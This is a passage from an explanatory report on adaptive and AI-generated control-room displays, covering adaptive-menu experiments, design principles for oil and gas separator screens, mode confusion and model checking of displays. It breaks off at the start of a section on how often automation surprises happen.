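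The keyhole also makes changes to the display easy to miss. People normally notice a sudden change because the movement draws their attention. If a blink, a glance away or a brief blank screen hides the moment of change, they can overlook even large differences, which is called change blindness. In 1997, Ronald Rensink and colleagues demonstrated this by alternating two versions of a photograph with a short blank between them. Viewers often needed many alternations to find the difference, although it was obvious once they knew where to look.

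Control-room operators create similar interruptions whenever they switch screens. Suppose the AI hides the steady pressure reading on the separator display while the operator is looking at another unit. When the operator comes back, nothing moves or flashes, and the display looks complete. Animating the change would not help, since nobody was looking at that screen when it happened.

Even without any adaptation, switching screens takes some effort because the operator must work out what the new view shows and how it relates to the old one. In 1984, David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, borrowed the film-editing term "visual momentum" to describe how well one view prepares the viewer for the next. In film, visual momentum is high when viewers can easily follow a cut between two shots without having to reorient themselves.

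Designers can help operators find their place when they switch displays by keeping an overview in sight, repeating landmarks from one display to the next, and letting neighbouring views overlap. For example, if the separator's outlet valve is at the lower right of both the Level 2 display and the more detailed Level 3 display, an operator looking at the valve on Level 2 is already looking in the right place when Level 3 opens. An AI that rearranges either display removes that advantage, even if the new layout is sensible on its own.

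### What the menu experiments measured

The most precise measurements of how a changed layout hinders users come from office software, where researchers can time hundreds of selections in an hour. These studies measure how people find things on a changing screen, but not how well operators understand a plant, and most participants had only minutes to learn the layout.

Early results seemed to conflict. In *Dynamic versus static menus* (Mitchell and Shneiderman, 1989), 63 people completed 24 tasks, half with menus in a fixed order and half with menus that kept moving the most frequently used items to the top. People performed worse with the changing menus, felt disoriented and strongly preferred the fixed ones, according to *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006). But Greenberg and Witten had reported in 1985 that an adaptive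 telephone directory was faster than a static one. Gajos and colleagues suggest that the directory, a nested menu with more than a thousand entries, was too large for anyone to learn by position. If so, its users had to search in either version, and rearranging the entries did not disrupt any learned positions.

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) had 27 students select items from three menus, each with a special section of four items at the top. In the static version, those four items never changed. In the adaptable version, participants chose them. In the adaptive version, the computer chose two frequently used items and two recently used ones, and it could replace one after every selection. Participants made the same 200 selections twice with each menu, and the researchers compared the second rounds, after participants had had some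 practice.

| Menu | Mean time for 200 selections | Participants who preferred it | Participants who found it most frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 306.5 seconds | 4 | 10 |
| Adaptable | 318.8 seconds | 15 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 331.6 seconds | 8 | 15 |

The adaptive menu was about 8 per cent slower than the static one, or an eighth of a second per selection. That delay is too small to affect how well anyone runs a refinery. The result is still instructive because the adaptive menu started with the same four items as the static one and followed a reasonable rule, yet ended up slower.

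The static menu had an unfair advantage, however, because Findlater and McGrenere chose its four top items by counting the selections that participants were about to make, which no plant designer can do. The adaptable menu is a more realistic alternative. The 22 participants who customised it properly took 300.7 seconds, almost exactly as long as they took with the ideal static menu. Most of those who did not customise had used the adaptable menu first, before they had seen the benefit of a good arrangement.

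Customising took 142 seconds on average. In the first round, the static menu saved about 83 seconds per 200 selections compared with the uncustomised adaptable menu, or roughly 0.4 seconds per selection. At that rate, someone would need about 340 selections to make up the time spent customising. The researchers took their sequences from an office assistant's real use of Microsoft Word, in which 200 selections represented about four weeks, so this would take around seven weeks.

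People also judged their own speed poorly. Sixteen participants thought they were most efficient with the adaptable menu, but on average they were not. It is worth having a display that operators like, but their speed with it still has to be measured.

Gajos and colleagues then compared ways of adapting Word's toolbars. One version copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. Another moved buttons from menus onto the main toolbar, which pushed neighbouring buttons aside. A third highlighted useful buttons in magenta. In a realistic editing task, the 26 volunteers clearly preferred the copying version to both the ordinary toolbar and the highlighting.

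A second experiment with eight researchers measured speed and left out the highlighting version. People were significantly faster with copied buttons than with the ordinary toolbar. Moving buttons should have saved more clicks, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach, but its speed advantage over the ordinary toolbar was not statistically significant. Gajos and colleagues attribute copying's success to spatial stability, since the familiar parts of the screen never changed. This is plausible, but the two adaptive versions did not differ significantly, and eight people are too few to settle it.

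*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) reports a later experiment on whether an adaptive system should be easy to predict or more often right. Twenty-three volunteers searched for buttons that they could find in their usual places or on an adaptive toolbar, which held the right button 50 or 70 per cent of the time. Its contents either followed a simple rule, showing the eight most recently used buttons, or changed at random.

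Raising the toolbar's accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent cut the average time for a set of tasks from 197 to 177 seconds. When the toolbar held the right button, people used it there 86 per cent of the time, up from 71. The predictable rule made no significant difference to speed (an average of 188 seconds, against 186 with random changes), but it raised people's rating of how much they felt in control from 3.7 to 4.7 out of 7. In a small follow-up with eye tracking, people looked at the toolbar in vain 34 per cent of the time with the predictable rule and 41 per cent with random changes, so with the rule they had probably learned something about when to trust it.

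Predictability may still matter in a control room. The ordinary toolbar and menus stayed in place throughout the experiment, so unpredictable changes never disrupted what participants had learned, and a wrong suggestion took little more than a glance to check. The experiment shows that unpredictable suggestions are tolerable beside a stable display, but it did not test unpredictable changes to the display itself.

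*Say It or Grab It?* (2026), a paper on mixed-reality interfaces, still cites these studies as the main evidence on adaptive and adaptable designs. Newer experiments have tested different kinds of change, with mixed results. In *Mind the Gaze* (2025), 22 people selected targets by looking at them, and one version of the interface adapted the targets to the viewing distance. Sixteen people ranked the adaptive version first or second out of four, and the experiment found no evidence that it was less usable than the static versions. By contrast, Öberg cites a 2025 study by Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues, which found that menus with temporary display effects can increase mental load compared with static menus. Neither study repeats the 2004 comparison.

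### How accurate does the system have to be?

A short calculation shows when adaptation saves time. Let *a* be its accuracy, meaning the share of lookups for which the system has put the right item in the convenient place. Finding an item takes t_hit when the system is right, t_miss when it is wrong, and t_static on a display that never changes. Adaptation saves time on average if

a·t_hit + (1 − a)·t_miss < t_static

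As long as a miss takes longer than a hit, this is the same as

a > (t_miss − t_static) / (t_miss − t_hit)

With invented times of 1.2 seconds for a hit, 3.5 for a miss and 2.0 for the static display, the right-hand side is 1.5 / 2.3, so the system must be right more than about 65 per cent of the time. Small changes in the situation change that figure a lot, as these invented cases show.

| Situation | Hit | Miss | Static | Accuracy needed |
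|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.2 s | 3.5 s | 2.0 s | 65% |
| The operator knows the fixed display better | 1.2 s | 3.5 s | 1.5 s | 87% |
| A miss leads to a hunt through several screens | 1.2 s | 10 s | 2.0 s | 91% |
| The original stays in place, so a miss costs only a glance | 1.2 s | 2.5 s | 2.0 s | 38% |

The more practice operators have with a fixed display, the better the AI must be to improve on it, so the same adaptive display could help a trainee and slow down a veteran. One of Findlater and McGrenere's participants said that adaptive menus are fast "before you know where things are really". The last row of the table supports copying an item rather than moving it, because an operator who finds nothing useful in the adaptive area can still look in the usual place.

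The formula treats the time for a hit as fixed, but it rises when people stop trusting the system. Tsandilas and schraefel (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, asked 12 volunteers to find country names in randomly ordered lists of 50, with four or eight names highlighted as suggestions. Five selections took 11.7 seconds when every suggestion was right, 21.3 seconds at 80 per cent accuracy and 29.1 seconds at 60 per cent. Most of the increase came from the misses, but the time to find a correctly highlighted name also rose, from 2.3 seconds to 2.7, as accuracy fell. At 60 per cent accuracy, nine of the 12 participants believed the system was wrong more than half the time.

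In half the trials, Tsandilas and schraefel also shrank the names that the system had not suggested. Participants were slightly faster with the shrunken names when the suggestions were perfect. When the suggestions were imperfect, participants made 105 errors with the shrunken names, compared with 42 when all the names stayed at full size. Any display that shrinks "unimportant" readings risks the same problem, because when the system misjudges what operators need, they have to find and click on something tiny.

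Tsandilas and schraefel argue that their suggestions probably saved time even at 60 per cent accuracy. They did not test a list without suggestions, so their data cannot show how accurate suggestions must be to save time. Their lists were also in random order, which made searching slow and gave participants no layout to learn. An operator who has used the same screen for years would be much harder to help.

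The formula also leaves out how a change affects later lookups. *A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption* models how a user's knowledge of an interface grows with learning, fades with forgetting and is disrupted when the interface changes. A system could use this model to weigh the long-term benefit of a better layout against that disruption. For a plant, this favours a few lasting improvements over frequent small ones, since operators can learn a new layout only if it stays unchanged for a while.

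### Routine days and rare upsets

An AI that adapts the display can be accurate on average but inaccurate in emergencies, because upsets are rare and it learns what operators need mostly from normal days. During an upset, faults may combine in a way that never appeared in the data, and sensors may drift or fail, so the AI may misjudge both the state of the plant and what the operator needs. A rule that promotes recently used readings has a similar weakness, because the readings that mattered during a quiet night are often the wrong ones when the separator is about to trip.

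Misses also take longer during an upset. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 990 of 1,000 lookups on the separator display happen in routine operation and 10 during one upset, and that the AI is right 91 per cent of the time in routine operation and 30 per cent in the upset. In both conditions, a hit takes 1.2 seconds and a lookup on the static display takes 2.0. A miss takes 3.5 seconds in routine operation but 20 in the upset, because the operator has to look through unfamiliar screens while alarms are sounding.

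| | Routine operation | Upset |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 990 | 10 |
| Average time with adaptation | 1.4 s | 14.4 s |
| Average time with the static display | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Total effect of adaptation | About 587 s saved | About 124 s lost |

Overall, the adaptive display is right 90 per cent of the time and saves nearly eight minutes, but the ten lookups during the upset take 144 seconds instead of 20. If the operator has ten minutes before the high-level alarm, the delay uses up about two of them.

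Lavie and Meyer (2010), in *Benefits and costs of adaptive user interfaces*, found the same pattern in a driving simulator. Participants drove while using an in-car information system at one of four levels of adaptivity. As Öberg summarises them, the driver did everything at the lowest level, chose from the system's suggestions at the second, and approved or rejected the system's choice at the third. At the highest level, the system chose and acted, and the driver could only accept or stop the action. Lavie and Meyer measured how long the tasks took and how much the car wandered in its lane.

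In familiar situations, the fully adaptive system helped everyone, especially older drivers. In unfamiliar situations, which the system was not adjusted to, mental workload rose substantially and performance suffered. The two intermediate levels kept drivers involved and helped them become more skilled at both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but could also cause problems when something unusual happened. The study used drivers in a simulator rather than process operators, and an in-car menu is simpler than a separator display, but it tests the worry directly. It suggests that a trial made up only of routine tasks would make full adaptation look better than it is.

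The AI specialist in Öberg's study similarly said that when operators must react quickly, additional adaptive behaviour can put them in a "danger zone", because the process keeps changing while they are still working out what has changed on the display.

### Öberg's six principles

Öberg tried to turn such concerns into rules for displays that use generative AI, with oil and gas separation as the main example. The study compares what interviewees said with published research on adaptive and safety-critical displays, and arrives at six design principles:

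1. **Keep the layout stable.** Adaptation happens inside predefined regions. The system does not reorganise the screen or move items inconsistently, and operators can learn how it behaves.
2. **Guide attention with restraint.** The system may emphasise, enlarge or filter information, but it reserves strong colour for deviations, alarms and critical states. Operators can always tell an AI suggestion from an alarm.
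3. **Add context to alarms.** The alarm list stays in its usual place, while the system supplies related readings, past patterns and possible actions.
4. **Gather information and connect it over time.** The system brings together facts from different sources and shows slow trends, delayed effects and earlier actions. At shift change, it summarises what is under way and what the next crew should expect.
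5. **Adapt less when time is short or confidence is low.** The system can offer analysis when operators have time to use it. In urgent or unfamiliar situations it does less, and it tells operators when it is uncertain.
6. **Make adaptation understandable and controllable.** The system explains why it has highlighted, filtered or suggested something. Operators can ask for help themselves and can override or ignore what the system offers.

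The evidence behind these principles is thin. Only two of the eight interviewees had operator roles, and neither worked in oil and gas. Öberg illustrated the principles with still pictures of a separator display, including one with an AI panel in a fixed position, but did not build a working prototype.

Six designers then tried three of the six principles (stable layout, restrained emphasis and alarm context) in a one-hour online workshop. They had ten minutes to read the principles and sketch a display. Four chose to work only with the alarm principle, and two used all three. They found the principles clear, but their sketches differed widely, even among those who had used the same one. Many added buttons and switches for calling up information by hand, perhaps out of habit or because they wanted operators to stay in charge. One asked how operators could know that the AI was still giving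 reliable information after some time in use. Öberg acknowledges that the workshop provides no evidence about whether any of the six principles helps operators.

The principles still fit the experimental results well, especially the emphasis on a stable layout. The fifth principle has a difficulty that Öberg does not discuss. If the system adapts freely on a quiet day and stops when an upset begins, the display changes just as the operator has to deal with the upset, and the operator loses help they have come to rely on. This is harmless only if the operator has kept using the fixed display. The fifth principle therefore depends on following the first strictly, with no important reading available only in the adaptive region.

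The second principle also needs a limit because it permits filtering, and a filter could hide the separator's pressure reading, as in the earlier example. A safer version would let the system de-emphasize a reading but never remove it or make it too small to read.

### Fixed places and one region for change

Together, the experiments and interviews support extending the layout suggested earlier for generated displays to adaptive displays in general. Items keep fixed positions, and the system changes only one reserved panel, though it can also draw attention to an item without moving it. If an item is temporarily unavailable, its place stays empty so that operators don't mistake another value for it.

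On the separator display, the level, pressure and valve bars would stay side by side. If the valve were unusually far open, the system might outline its bar and place copies of the valve and pressure trends in the reserved region. The operator could use the copies, or ignore them and look at the originals. If the AI had chosen the wrong trends, the operator would lose only the time it took to glance at them.

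The evidence for emphasis is weaker than the evidence for copying, so emphasis needs care. In the 2006 toolbar study by Gajos and colleagues, people found the magenta highlights distracting, and some said the highlights made it harder to find what they wanted. That version could highlight up to eight buttons at once. A control-room display with a grey background should need far fewer highlights, and they should not look like alarms. A highlight should also stay on until the operator has had a chance to see it, since change blindness makes a brief flash on an unwatched screen useless.

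A reserved region also has a drawback, because people must look in two places. In the 2008 study, ten of the 23 participants wanted the adaptive toolbar closer to the buttons it copied. Participants in the earlier study complained about this mainly during fast, repetitive button-pressing. During realistic editing, they liked having everything for the task in one place. Diagnosing a fault in a separator is more like editing than rapid button-pressing, so a reserved region should suit it reasonably well, preferably if the region is right beside the process graphic.

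Designers will sometimes need to change the permanent layout as well. One interviewee told Öberg that people keep adding to plant displays and rarely take anything away, and another said that crowding makes operators miss things. Such changes are better made rarely and all at once. Gajos and colleagues point out that menus with a separate top section did well in a 1994 study that rearranged them once per session, but badly in a 2004 study where they could change after every selection. Hill and colleagues also warn that unnecessary differences between displays add to the training users need. A plant could collect the AI's layout suggestions over several months, let operators review them, and introduce the accepted ones together with training.

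This design keeps much of the benefit suggested by O'Hara and colleagues' findings. During a busy period, the system can still fetch the pressure trend that an overloaded operator would not have opened. New operators find the work especially demanding at first, according to Öberg's paper-mill interviewee. They may gain the most from the design, because they know the layout least well and so have to search the most. They are also the most likely to rely on the reserved region and never learn the rest of the display. Trainers would need to have them practise with the region switched off, so they can find the pressure themselves when the AI fetches the wrong trend.

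## Mode confusion: when one display can mean two different things

Fixed positions help operators find a reading, but operators can still misinterpret what they see there. If the place for the separator's level is empty, the level may be normal, or it may have risen since the AI hid it. Aviation researchers call this kind of misunderstanding mode confusion, and they have developed a way to search a design for it before anyone uses the system.

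### Modes, mode errors and mode confusion

A mode is a state of a system that determines how the system behaves and what its displays and controls mean. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player but turns off the television, because the remote is still in TV mode. The remote works as designed, and the person presses the intended button.

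The psychologist Donald Norman classed such slips as mode errors in the early 1980s. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one configuration of a device when the device is in another. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that treats the same input differently in different modes, so the user's mistake is only half the explanation. *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, a list in the book *Designing with the Mind in Mind*, includes Norman's 1983 remedy, which was to keep the system's state clearly visible, ideally in an unambiguous form.

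Mode confusion is the mistaken belief behind the error, and people can hold it without touching anything. In 1995 Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots, argued that this had become more important because newer automation also changes mode by itself. Pilots have to track changes they did not make, and they can err by failing to step in. An operator who wrongly thinks the separator's level is normal will probably also fail to step in.

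The figures on the frequency of mode confusion come from aviation. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites a study that found 184 incidents involving mode awareness in NASA's safety reporting system. In an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, 73 per cent said they had at some time accidentally selected a wrong mode, and 61 per cent agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise. None of these figures is a rate per flight, but the problem was clearly not confined to a few careless people.

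Displays, like controls, can have modes. On a moving map, an arrow pointing up the screen means north in one setting and straight ahead in another. The configurations of an adaptive display are also modes. A screen without highlights means that nothing is wrong if the AI is showing every reading, but only that nothing is wrong with the visible readings if it is hiding some.

### Changes that nobody commanded

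An indirect mode change is one the automation makes without an explicit command from the operator. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2000), in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, found one in a flight management system they partly invented and modeled on an MD-11 pilot's guide. The aircraft descends along a planned path. If it is still too fast as it nears the altitude where a speed limit begins, the automation stops the descent and enters an overspeed mode. The pilots get a message about the speed limit, but the panel that normally shows the current mode does not change. Once the aircraft has slowed, the message disappears and the descent resumes.

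An adaptive display makes indirect mode changes by definition. Joshi and colleagues point out that designers cannot eliminate these changes without losing the benefits of delegating work to automation. Designers can, however, make sure that operators can tell when a change has happened.

In 1997, software safety specialist Nancy Leveson and her colleagues linked six design features to mode confusion, including indirect changes. The separator examples here are invented.

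| Design feature | Example on the separator display |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | An empty space can mean a normal level or a high one that the AI has hidden. |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Clicking a bar opens its trend in one layout and its faceplate in another. |
| Indirect mode change | The AI hides a reading because it has been steady for an hour. |
| Operator authority limit | During an upset, the system refuses to let the operator close the outlet valve. |
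| Unintended side effect | Silencing the level alarm also shrinks the level bar. |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The AI takes over the valve, and the faceplate looks the same as before. |

A display can be inconsistent in subtle ways. In the system that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed, "ADD DRAG" requires the pilot to use the speed brakes, while "REDUCE DRAG" requires no action, because the automation will add thrust if the aircraft slows further. The two messages look like a pair, so a pilot could reasonably expect them to work alike.

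A feature on Leveson's list deserves a closer look, but some of these features are useful. Joshi and colleagues note that a side effect can be a convenient shortcut, such as switching a system on when the pilot selects one of its functions, and that pilots who expect the shortcut would be confused without it. Engineers need to define such features precisely to search a large design for them. Byrnes and Sturton (2020) define each of four kinds of flaw, including indirect mode changes and inconsistent behaviour, as a single property that a specification either has or lacks.

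### The machine, the operator's model and the display

In 2002 Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a more general account, in which mode confusion is a mismatch between two state machines. A state machine is a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For example, a valve controller has automatic and manual states, and pressing a button on the faceplate switches it between them.

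One of the two machines describes how the equipment behaves, and the other describes how the operator thinks it behaves. The operator's model is normally much simpler. The analyst runs the two side by side on the same events, but gives the operator's model only the operator's own actions and what the operator can see. A list of tasks specifies which states of the equipment the operator needs to tell apart.

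The display connects the two. Mathematically, it is a map that assigns an appearance to each state of the machine, usually the same appearance to many states. This merging is necessary. A valve controller may pass through thousands of internal states while its faceplate reads "automatic", and no operator wants to know about them. The analyst must find out which merges are safe.

Degani and Heymann's approach distinguishes three kinds of mismatch:

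- In an **error state**, the operator's model puts the machine in one condition when it is in another that the task requires the operator to tell apart. The operator thinks the level is normal, and it is high.
- In a **blocking state**, the machine can make a change that is missing from the operator's model. Silencing an alarm shrinks the level bar, and nobody told the operator that it would.
- In an **augmenting state**, the operator's model includes a change that the machine will not make. The operator expects a click on the empty space to bring the reading back, but the system has locked the layout.

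*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013), a review of the field, gives a telephone example that also fits the third description, although the example comes from a different method. A caller puts a friend on hold to ring the emergency services, then tries to put the emergency operator on hold to pass instructions to the friend. Some telephone systems do not allow emergency calls to be put on hold, so the caller cannot get back to the friend to pass on the instructions.

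The test for error states that depend on the display alone is short. Let look(s) be the appearance of the display when the machine is in state s, and let action(s) be what that state requires of the operator. The display passes if, for every pair of states s and t,

if action(s) ≠ action(t), then look(s) ≠ look(t)

Two states that call for different actions must never look the same. Joshi and colleagues proved that their flight guidance system meets a stricter requirement, that any two states with different modes must have different indications, even if they call for the same action from the pilot. The stricter test doesn't require a list of tasks, but it also rejects displays that harmlessly show two modes the same way.

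### Four states of the separator

Suppose the display highlights the separator's level bar when the level is above 60 per cent, and the AI hides any reading that has been steady for an hour and shows the level again only at the 70 per cent alarm. Each rule seems reasonable. The level can be normal or high, and its reading can be shown or hidden, which makes four states.

| Level | Reading | What the operator sees | What the state calls for |
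|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Shown | Plain bar | Carry on |
| High | Shown | Highlighted bar | Find the cause and lower the level |
| Normal | Hidden | Empty space | Carry on |
| High | Hidden | Empty space | Find the cause and lower the level |

Four states make six pairs, four of which combine a normal level with a high one. The display passes for three of those four. It fails for the pair in which both readings are hidden, because the empty space looks the same at either level.

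The result is worse for an operator who looks only for highlights, which grey screens with sparing colour encourage. Neither a plain bar nor an empty space is highlighted, so three of the four states look alike to that operator, including one in which the level is high.

An operator might try to make up for the empty space by remembering the last reading. Running the two state machines side by side shows how this goes wrong.

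| Event | Actual state | What the operator sees | Operator's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Normal, shown | Plain bar | Normal |
| The AI hides the steady reading | Normal, hidden | Empty space | Normal |
| The level rises to 65 per cent | High, hidden | Empty space | Normal |

Two events are enough to produce an error state, without any carelessness by the operator. Worse, if the level rises to 65 per cent and stays there for an hour, the AI classifies it as steady and hides it, and the highlight disappears. An operator who had been watching the highlight would naturally conclude that the level had returned to normal.

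The obvious fix is to let the AI hide the level only while it is normal, and to show the reading again as soon as the level rises above 60 per cent instead of 70. A high level is then never hidden, so an empty space always means a normal level, and the display passes.

### Stale data and a second repair

The repair works only while the data are current. Suppose the signal from the level sensor stops and the system keeps using the last value, 50 per cent. The real level could be anything. Operators should check it another way, such as by having someone read the gauge on the vessel. But the AI still treats the level as normal and may hide it from the display.

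Under the original rules, "nothing highlighted" could now mean a normal level, a high level that the AI has hidden, or no current information. The repair rules out the hidden high level but leaves the other two meanings. A plain bar or an empty space may be either live or stale. Two of the eight pairs of states that now call for different actions fail the test.

A better fix changes both the rules and the appearance of the bar. The AI may dim a normal reading but never remove it. The bar is always highlighted when the level is high. When the data stop, the bar becomes hatched and shows the time of the last update, and the AI may not dim it.

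| State | What the operator sees | What the state calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, live | Plain bar | Carry on |
| Normal, live, dimmed by the AI | Dimmed bar | Carry on |
| High, live | Highlighted bar | Find the cause and lower the level |
| Stale | Hatched bar with time of last update | Check the level another way |

In five of the six pairs, the two bars call for different actions and look different. The operator can safely confuse the remaining pair, the plain and dimmed bars. When the two state machines run again, a rising level or a lost signal always changes the bar, and the change lasts as long as the condition does, so an operator who was looking elsewhere can still read the bar correctly on returning.

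This improves on the earlier idea of leaving a missing item's place empty, which gives operators no reason for the absence.

The result also depends on which states the analyst included. If the system takes 30 seconds to detect that the signal has stopped, the data are stale during that time but the bar still looks plain. When the analyst adds this state, the display fails again, though only for those 30 seconds. A sensor that sticks while sending plausible, slightly varying values is harder to handle, because the system may never detect the fault. Redesigning the bar cannot help with that, so the plant would need a second level sensor or a level calculated from the flows in and out.

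### What model checking has found

An engineer can easily check one reading by hand, but a whole screen has too many states. Each reading can be shown or hidden, and its condition can be normal, high or stale. That gives six states per reading, so ten independent readings have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. Engineers check these with a model checker, a program that tries every possible event in every reachable state. If two states break the rule, the program prints the sequence of events that led to them, much like the separator table above.

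The best-known demonstration is *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002), which starts from an incident in a NASA simulator study where 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions. One crew, in an MD-88, had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed a function called altitude capture to stop the climb there. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off and disarmed capture because it had already triggered. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and with capture disarmed, nothing remained to stop the climb. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

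The only sign that capture had disarmed was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small window. As with the separator's empty space, the pilots had to notice something missing and know what its absence meant.

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables, its climbing mode and whether capture was armed. A third variable represented a pilot's plausible belief that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude. The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s computer.

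Rushby then tried a repair that Leveson and a colleague had proposed after examining the design by hand. It kept capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude, but the program found a new mismatch. If the pilot pressed the altitude-hold button during the climb, the autopilot disarmed capture while the pilot would still think it was armed. Rushby corrected this, and the program found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off, the pilot would think capture was cancelled, but the aircraft would continue to level off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore that button press, and the program then searched all seven remaining states and found no mismatch.

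The last correction is somewhat doubtful because the program checked the design against the pilot in Rushby's model, who knows that the autopilot will ignore the button. A real pilot might not know this, and Joshi and colleagues treat ignored commands as a possible source of confusion in their own right. Rushby also had "no idea" whether the model matched the real autopilot, so the work demonstrates a method but provides little evidence about the safety of the MD-88.

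In a further experiment, Rushby added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment, and a light that was on whenever capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, the program found no action that would have a surprising result. So an indicator can make up for poor memory if people look at it.

Joshi and colleagues worked on a larger example, a representative specification of a flight guidance system. They started with 19 known ways for the system to enter its default roll mode and tried to prove there were no others, but found two more. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had been unable to write a complete list.

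They also found a hidden mode, a difference in behaviour that the pilot cannot see. Pressing one switch could turn the mode indications off or leave them on, depending on a setting shown only on the copilot's screen. They thought this was probably not a significant danger. The equivalent in a control room would be a button whose effect depends on what a colleague at the next desk has open.

The closest published case to the separator comes from medicine. Bolton and colleagues describe a check of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein. The top line of its screen was supposed to show one of three messages when, and only when, the pump was delivering a drug. Model checking showed that pressing a function key during delivery could replace the message with something else, so a nurse could look at the pump and see no sign that it was running.

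Researchers have also reversed the procedure by having a computer work out what the display must distinguish. As Bolton and colleagues explain, Heymann and Degani's method groups all the machine's states by what the operator needs to tell apart, then merges states within each group wherever this causes no inconsistency. For the repaired separator, the level would need three appearances: normal, high and stale. The dimmed bar is optional, so a designer could leave it out if the screen is already crowded.

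All these results concern models, and a mismatch in a model does not prove that anyone will be confused. Bolton and colleagues recommend that specialists examine each mismatch, if necessary in experiments with users. They also found no study comparing methods that model what operators believe with methods that model how operators pursue their goals. There is good evidence that model checking finds real design flaws, but evidence that removing them reduces accidents would be much harder to get.

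### Where the method stops

Model checking needs a finite set of states, but many quantities in a plant vary continuously. The separator example avoided this problem by dividing the level into normal and high. That is enough to show whether two situations look alike, but not whether the operator has ten minutes or ten seconds to respond. Some methods handle continuous quantities directly, but Bolton and colleagues' review put their limit then at about half a dozen variables. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulation to search for surprises, so that each method can make up for weaknesses in the other.

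A credible model of the operator is harder to obtain. Norman observed that people's mental models are incomplete and unstable and have vague boundaries, which makes them hard to write down as state machines. People also forget parts of their models. Bolton and colleagues describe work by Denis Javaux, who started with a model of everything a pilot needed to know and let the rarely used parts fade. The faded model led to confusion about an autopilot in rare conditions. Operators of an adaptive display could likewise forget a layout that appears only in emergencies.

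*HIFuzz* (2023), a paper on testing small drones, makes the objection more generally, arguing that formal methods are only as good as their assumptions and that, in a new field, models of how people will use or misuse a system are unlikely to be complete. Rushby answers that the aim is to find design flaws, not to prove that none exist. A plausible model taken from training material is good enough to expose a bad design, even if no operator thinks exactly that way. This answer is convincing as long as nobody treats a search that finds no flaws as proof that the design is safe.

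Some causes of mode confusion lie outside both state machines, such as a rushed handover or a manual written for an older version of the software. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a hazard analysis to find such causes. The analysis covers people and organisations as well as software and would be a sensible addition to model checking, although it does not search every sequence of events.

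### Checking a display that AI selects or generates

Learned and generated displays make both requirements harder to meet. Nobody can write down exactly when a trained model will change the layout, or list every layout a language model might draw. Operators are also unlikely to form a stable mental model of a screen that changes each time they see it.

Engineers would usually restrict the AI to a limited set of approved layouts and verify those. This is practical even for a learned display, because the analyst does not have to model how the AI chooses among them. Rushby deliberately left physically impossible sequences of events in the autopilot model. If a model that allows more than the real system can do contains no mismatch, the real system contains none either. An analyst could likewise let the modeled AI switch to any approved layout at any moment. If no sequence of switches makes two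 different situations look the same, retraining the AI cannot introduce that fault, as long as the layouts and the rules for displaying each reading stay fixed.

Generated displays need tighter limits. Suppose the reserved panel beside the separator graphic has three slots, and the language model fills them from 12 approved trends. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 arrangements. Each trend can be normal, high or stale, which gives 27 combinations for each arrangement and 35,640 states in all, few enough for a model checker to examine easily. It could check whether every trend has its label and whether stale data always look stale. It should also confirm that a copy in the panel never differs from the original, because showing two different values for the same level would be worse than showing one.

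Engineers would not have to write each of these checks from scratch. *Evaluation of Formal IDEs for Human-Machine Interface Design and Analysis* (2017), which compares software tools for this kind of work, cites earlier research on reusable patterns and templates for verifying interfaces. Free text is a problem for any such scheme. If the language model may also write "level stable" under a trend, there are again too many possible displays to list, and the sentence may be false. A plant could limit the panel to approved phrases that fixed rules select from live data.

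Templates can guarantee that operators can read the panel, but not that it shows what they need. A panel that left out the vessel pressure could still pass every check. Designers could require the valve trend to always appear with the pressures on both sides of the valve, but they can write such rules only for faults they have thought of. For any other fault, operators still depend on the fixed display.

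## Automation surprise in four accidents

An automation surprise occurs when a system does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Operators who are wrong about a system's mode often find out only through such a surprise. Suppose the separator's level controller has switched to manual, but the operator believes it is still in automatic. That mistaken belief is mode confusion, and the surprise comes later, when the level rises and the valve doesn't move.

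Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* identifies two main causes of automation surprise, a poor mental model and poor information about the state of the automation. An operator has a poor mental model if they never learned that the controller switches to manual when its sensor fails. An operator who knows this still has poor information if the screen does not show that the switch has happened. Training can correct the first problem but not the second. To use even a good mental model, operators must know where to find the current information, look there, read it correctly and combine it with what they already know.

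### How often surprises happen

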